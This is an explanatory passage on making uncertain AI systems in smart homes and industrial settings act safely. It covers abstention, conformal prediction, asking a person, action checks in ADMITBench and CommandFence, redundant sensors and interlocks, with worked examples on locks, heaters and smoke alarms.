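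Recalibration can still prevent a wrong action. If a system acts only when its confidence is at least 95%, and recalibration lowers its confidence in a wrong diagnosis from 95% to 91%, the system doesn't act. But, as in the example of the two locks, recalibration can't separate strangers from residents when the system assigns them the same confidence.

### Acting less often

A system that is allowed to abstain can lower its error rate by handling fewer cases. Both Guo et al. and *From Sensors to Silicon* ranked cases by how certain the system was and measured the errors among the most certain.

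| Share of cases the system acts on | Errors in workers' activities | Errors in device faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.2% | 8.2% |
| 90% | – | 5.6% |
| 80% | – | 3.2% |
| 70% | – | 2.1% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.8% | – |

A system that acts only on its most confident answers also withholds some correct ones. Of 1,000 activity labels, 232 were wrong. Acting on only the 500 most confident labels leaves about 42 errors but withholds about 310 correct labels. Even among the most confident tenth, 2.8% were wrong, which is too many for a lock that can tolerate errors at most 1% of the time.

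Those figures come from undamaged sensor data. For damaged data, Guo and colleagues built a gate that assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.30 to handing the case over, and 0.10 to requesting fresh data from one sensor. The gate estimates the chance of an error and how much fresh data would reduce it, then picks the option with the lowest expected penalty.

The gate cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 33.03% to 13.84%, but it accepted only 33.64% of cases, requested new data in 8.89% and handed over 57.47%. Out of 1,000 cases, a system that accepts everything makes 330 errors, while this one accepts 336 answers and gets 47 of them wrong. The published figures imply about 12 more errors after requests for new data, because the system releases the updated answer without checking it again.

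| Policy with damaged sensors | Wrong among accepted answers | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 33.03% | 0.33 |
| Same mix of actions, chosen at random | 32.86% | 0.319 |
| Gate using confidence alone | 14.68% | 0.250 |
| Full gate | 13.84% | 0.240 |

Handing over every case would give a loss of 0.30. The system that accepted everything had a higher loss, so it was worse than no automation. Most of the improvement came from ordinary abstention, and the more elaborate gate added little. Choosing actions at random in the same proportions hardly helped, which shows that the model's confidence carried useful information about its errors.

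That information was much poorer for some activities. When workers were simply standing, the model mislabelled them 76.3% of the time. The gate accepted 16.1% of these cases, and every label it accepted was wrong. A home system could have the same weakness with a rare but important event, such as somebody lying on the floor, and its average error rate wouldn't reveal it.

Gaus and colleagues combined abstention with recalibration. Their device assists only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise follows the person's movement without adding force. At a threshold of 50%, 62% of its actions were right with the original confidence scores and 80% with the recalibrated ones. The paper reports this as a 47% improvement, but a rise from 62% to 80% is a relative improvement of 29%. The recalibrated version also acted less than half as often, so part of the gain came from being more selective.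 Raising the threshold on the original scores might have had a similar effect, but it would be hard to choose the right threshold because changing it made little difference until it was extreme.

The researchers also give a lower limit on how often such a device is right when it acts. If τ is the threshold and ε the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group above it, then

share of actions that are right ≥ τ − ε

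For a lock with a threshold of 99% and a gap of one percentage point, the guarantee is only 98%, so the error rate could be as high as 2%, double what the owner meant to accept.

Gaus and colleagues replayed recorded kitchen scenes and didn't connect a physical device. People with tremor move differently from those in the recordings, so the confidence figures might need correcting again for each patient.

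### Keeping every plausible answer

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that should contain the right one at least as often as the user chooses. Suppose an owner wants at least 90% and has checked 19 past visits to the door:

1. For each visit, the owner subtracts the probability the model gave to the true label from 1. A resident whom the model labelled correctly with 97% confidence scores 0.03. If the model gave the truth only 5%, the score is 0.95.
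2. The owner sorts the scores from low to high and takes number (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose that score is 0.80.
3. For each new visitor, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

If the model gives 0.60 to "resident", 0.39 to "stranger" and 0.01 to "nobody", the system keeps the first two labels and the lock stays shut. If the model gives 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the system keeps only "resident" and the door opens.

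A stranger whom the model labels "resident" with 97% confidence therefore still gets in. The 90% guarantee is an average over all visits, including those where the lock does nothing. Suppose 1,000 visits produce 800 sets with a single answer, and 100 of the 1,000 sets omit the correct answer. All 100 mistakes could be among the 800 single-answer sets, which would make 12.5% of the lock's decisions wrong.

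The sets can be fairly small. Guo and colleagues aimed to include the right activity in 90% of sets and achieved 92.9%, with an average of 1.8 of the seven activities per set. A higher target makes the sets larger. In *From Sensors to Silicon*, the sets for cases with several simultaneous faults contained 1.68 diagnoses on average at a 90% target and 3.85 at 99%.

A system doesn't always need to narrow the set of possible answers to one. If a lock can't tell which of two sisters is at the door but both live there, it can open. The controller in *From Sensors to Silicon* likewise looks for a repair that is acceptable under every diagnosis in the set. It broke a limit on delay, energy, quality or risk in 2.7% of its repairs, compared with 16.8% for a controller that acted on the top diagnosis alone. It acted in 86.8% of cases and, in the rest, either went to a safe state or handed the decision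 to a person.

### When the checked cases go out of date

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. This condition fails when a household takes in a lodger or leaves for the summer, or when habits across a city change with the seasons.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) tests a digital twin of Melbourne's streets that predicts the readings of 58 pedestrian counters and raises an alarm when the real counts differ too much. The researchers used data from July to December 2022 to set a threshold that should have caused false alarms in 1% of hours, but the rate over the next two years was 2.4%.

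An adaptive threshold brought it down to 1.1%. After each hour, the system changes its working alarm rate, αₜ, according to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + ρ × (0.01 − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if there wasn't, and ρ sets the size of the steps. If ρ is 0.005, an alarm lowers the working rate by 0.00495 and a quiet hour raises it by 0.00005. The two balance at one alarm in 100 hours. The cost is a weaker promise, since the 1% now holds only in the long run and not for any particular hour.

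The researchers then replayed data from the pandemic, when pedestrian counts fell to roughly a tenth of their usual level. In the first month, the twin raised an alarm in 68% of hours with the original conformal threshold and 42% with the adaptive one. Over the whole period, from March 2020 to October 2021, the rates were 27% and 6%. The adaptive threshold took 19 days to settle, compared with 88 for the original, but both would have been useless in the first weeks.

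This way of adapting could be dangerous in a home alarm. The formula counts every alarm as a mistake, so a real problem that lasts for weeks would also make the system less sensitive. Gradual changes are already hard to detect. When the researchers falsified counts slowly over 30 days, the best version of the twin missed 26% of the attacks for at least a week.

### When an assistant should ask

If the system can reach a person, it can ask a question instead of just holding back. It should ask when its confidence is below the threshold from earlier, which is 1 minus the ratio of the trouble of a question to the harm of a mistake. If switching the wrong lamp is twice as annoying as a question, the threshold is 50%. If a mistake with a heater is 20 times as bad as a question, the threshold is 95%.

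KnowNo, a method introduced in 2023 by researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, used conformal prediction to decide whether a robot should act or ask for help. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability, and the system keeps the plausible ones. If only one step is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, for instance because the person asked for "the bowl" and there are two bowls, the robot asks for help.

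Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, studied models that report no internal probabilities. They showed a small 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the moments before a person acted in a kitchen and had it predict the action five times. One of their measures of confidence is the share of runs that agree. If a home assistant interpreted a mumbled request as "porch light" in three of five runs and "porch heater" in the other two, its confidence in the light would be 60%, and it could ask which one the person meant.

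Combining five runs had mixed results. A single run was better calibrated for the top prediction than any of the three ways of combining them, but a method that compared how the runs ranked each pair of actions was better at separating predictions worth acting on from those worth holding back. Du and colleagues tested only the confidence figures and didn't have the model ask anyone questions. Agreement between runs also fails as a safeguard when the model is consistently wrong. If all five runs wrongly produce "porch heater", confidence is 100% and the assistant doesn't ask.

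Any rule that asks the owner only when confidence is low will miss confident errors. Model B, the overconfident lock from earlier, labelled 130 people "resident" with 77% confidence, and 100 of them were residents. Asking the owner about those 130 would save the residents from using their keys. But the lock would still open, without asking, for the 20 strangers it labelled "resident" with 99% confidence.

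### Whether people check what they approve

Asking the owner before every unlocking, however confident the model is, won't stop errors if the owner approves without checking. With model B, the owner would get 820 questions about its confident labels, and "yes" would be the right answer to 800 of them. An owner who always taps "yes" would be right 97.6% of the time but would let in all 20 strangers.

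The main objection to human confirmation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) warn in *ADMITBench* that confident but wrong advice can add to this bias. The objection is serious, because some reviewers of the school gun detectors' alerts approved wrong ones, though others rejected them.

The owner of the example lock would have to stop at least 12 of the 20 strangers for the lock to be better than an ordinary key. Using a key gives a total loss of 900. The lock's loss starts at 100 because it refuses some residents, and each stranger who gets in adds 99. Stopping only 12 strangers leaves almost no margin for the trouble of answering 820 questions. If the owner stopped all 20, the lock would be better as long as answering a question was at least slightly less trouble than using a key.

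When an owner is asked to approve unlocking a door, the wording of the question probably matters. "Resident at the door. Open?" invites the owner to agree with the model's answer. A clear picture with the question "Who is this?" makes the owner look before answering. The lock should also stay shut if the owner doesn't reply, since they may be asleep or driving and haven't given approval.

### A right diagnosis and a wrong action

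A confident diagnosis is weak evidence that the proposed response is safe. *ADMITBench*, a framework for testing AI advice in industrial plants, assesses the action separately from the diagnosis. Misra and colleagues give the example of a chemical reactor that has lost its cooling. A model may identify the fault correctly and still recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading, exceeds the model's authority or comes too late.

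The framework puts each proposed action through five checks:

1. Is the record of the proposed action complete and valid?
2. Is the evidence current, and does it fit the state of the plant?
3. Does the action deal with the hazard that matters?
4. Do the procedures and the model's authority allow it?
5. Are the physical consequences acceptable over a fixed period?

An action that fails any check is ruled out, which is stricter than using an average score. *ADMITBench* ranks acceptable actions with a formula that gives physical consequences a weight of 30%. By that formula alone, an action with disastrous consequences and perfect marks elsewhere would score 70%, but the framework's rules exclude it from scoring.

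*ADMITBench* counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions. One test case, set in a distillation column, requires the model to pass the decision to somebody with more authority instead of adjusting the equipment itself. A model can therefore do the right thing without knowing exactly what is wrong. *ADMITBench* hasn't yet reported results for any model, so it explains how a right diagnosis can lead to a wrong action, but not how often this happens.

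In a smart home, two apps that are each sensible can be dangerous together. *CommandFence*, by Xiao, Jia and colleagues, describes an example from earlier research. One app turns on the sprinklers when it detects a fire, and the other shuts off the main water supply when it detects water on the floor. The second app correctly detects the water, but shutting off the supply stops the sprinklers and may let the house burn down.

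### Trying a command in a virtual home

CommandFence, published in 2022, tries commands in a digital twin before the real devices receive them. It works in four steps:

1. The system intercepts the command on the owner's phone.
2. It copies the current state of the home into a virtual one and runs the command there.
3. It predicts which human activity, such as going to sleep or leaving the house, could make the result most dangerous, and simulates that too.
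4. It sends the command to the real home if the risk stays below a limit, and drops it otherwise.

The third step lets it block a command that is harmless now but might not be later. For example, opening a window is safe while somebody is in the room but risky if they then leave.

Xiao and colleagues collected 232,315 records of home states from two flats, each with three volunteers and the same 38 devices. They ran the system on 553 official apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. It flagged 44, and a manual check confirmed that 34 could lead to a risky state, 31 of which had not been reported before. The results don't show how many risky apps it missed among the other 509. The system also caught all 17 apps that other researchers had written with deliberate logic errors, and 7 of 10 malicious ones. The three it missed leaked information from the phone but didn't endanger the home. The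 system's checks delayed commands by about 0.17 seconds on average.

The model behind these decisions was best at recognising the most dangerous states, judging 98.3% of them correctly, compared with only 76.3% of the harmless ones. A cautious bias makes sense for a safety check, but harmless states are far more common at home, so the system could block many ordinary commands. An owner whose lights often don't respond may switch the safety check off.

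A trial run in the virtual home is also unreliable if the home's information is wrong. In the sleeping household described earlier, the twin had recorded that nobody was home. Arming the alarm in an empty house looks safe, so a trial run would let the command through. CommandFence did check for sleep, but it inferred it from a heart rate below 50 beats per minute, and many people's hearts beat faster than that while they sleep. The tests also left out changes in the surroundings, such as a heater warming a room until a window opens. Even an accurate record isn't enough if the simulated device behaves differently from the real one, as *SimVerity* found with lights.

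People also have to decide what counts as dangerous. CommandFence's list puts closed windows during a fire at the highest risk level, although opening them could feed the fire with fresh air. A trial run applies such judgements consistently, whether or not they're right.

### A second source of evidence

A second sensor can catch an error that the first model is sure about, if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a home has two alarm detectors like the one described earlier, each of which catches 95% of break-ins and wrongly flags 0.1% of 73,000 other events a year. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how the system combines them:

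| Rule | Break-ins detected | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 73 |
| Alarm only if both agree | 90.25% | 0.07 |
| Alarm if either one detects something | 99.75% | 146 |

Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the number of missed break-ins. That suits a siren that brings the police. For smoke, where a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm, the system should respond to either sensor.

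Real errors are rarely independent. For example, a cat can trigger both a camera and a motion sensor. If the second detector also responds to one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the owner gets about seven false alarms a year. That is more than the one every 14 years expected with independent errors, but still far fewer than the 73 a year from the first detector alone.

Physical facts can also serve as a second source of evidence. For example, the number of people walking into a junction must match the number walking out, apart from those who use a nearby building or station. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues built this rule into their digital twin and tested it against simulated attackers who falsified five counters so that the false readings agreed with each other. With the rule, the median time to detection fell from 95 hours to 31.

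The rule worked because it described the real streets. In a test, it reduced the maximum damage from an undetected attacker by 39%, but by only 9% when the researchers replaced the street map with a network that merely linked nearby places. The protection weakened as the attacker controlled more counters. With one counter, an attacker could misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian traffic without the rule and 4.3% with it. When the attacker controlled a third of the counters, the rule reduced the damage by only 19%.

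A similar rule applies to homes, because people can't leave without going through a door. If no outside door has opened since the last movement indoors, the record "nobody home" must be wrong, however confident the model is. This check would have prevented the false alarm at 3 a.m. in the sleeping household. But the check needs a reliable door sensor, and the one in the *SimVerity* tests recorded 85 changes when there should have been 40.

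### Limits in the device itself

The last safeguard is an interlock, a fixed rule or mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the model decides. A heater, for example, can have a switch that cuts the power at a set temperature, however confident the model is. An interlock can also be software, such as Google's ban on outside agents unlocking doors.

Misra and colleagues trace the idea to runtime assurance, an approach from control engineering. A simpler, trusted module supervises a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. If the module can no longer guarantee safety, it switches control to a verified fallback. In a home, the language model could run the heating while a basic thermostat keeps every room between 12°C and 26°C.

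Time limits reduce the harm from errors that get through. If a heater takes 15 to 20 minutes to warm a room by 1°C, a 30-minute limit on unconfirmed commands limits the unwanted warming to about 2°C. Time limits are much less useful for a lock, since a stranger needs only a few seconds to get in.

A short lockout can also stop a device from switching back and forth. Gaus and colleagues use a higher threshold to start assisting and a lower one to stop, and they ignore further changes for a brief time after each switch. If the thresholds were 80% and 60%, a confidence that wavered around 70% would not switch the device. A similar limit could keep a faulty app from flashing the lights, which CommandFence rates as highly dangerous because it can cause seizures. However, a lockout also delays correcting a wrong action. A front-door lock should be able to relock at once, even if it has to wait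 before unlocking again.

Interlocks stop only the dangers that somebody foresaw and that a simple mechanism can detect. A temperature switch can detect when a heater gets too hot, but no simple mechanism can distinguish a stranger from a resident, so a door lock has to rely more on confirmation and a second source of evidence. Interlocks can also conflict with one another, as the sprinklers and the water valve did.

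### What four devices should do

When an AI system is uncertain, doing nothing is safe for some devices and dangerous for others. If a lock stays shut, a resident has to look for a key, but a family may sleep through a fire if a smoke alarm stays quiet. The settings in the table are design judgements based on these differences, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

| Device | When the model is unsure | Limits that hold even when it is sure |
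|---|---|---|
| Light | Choose the likeliest reading of the request, or leave the light as it is | The wall switch always works; the light can't flash rapidly; stairs stay lit while a sensor detects movement |
| Heater | Keep a moderate temperature and ask | The power cuts out at a fixed temperature; unconfirmed commands expire; the room can't fall below a set minimum |
| Lock | Stay shut to people outside, send the owner a picture, and accept a key or PIN | The inside handle always opens the door, even in a power cut; a face or voice alone never unlocks it; repeated failed attempts block further ones for a while |
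| Smoke alarm | Sound the alarm | No model can silence it while the sensor measures dangerous smoke; a manual pause ends by itself; the siren works without a network |
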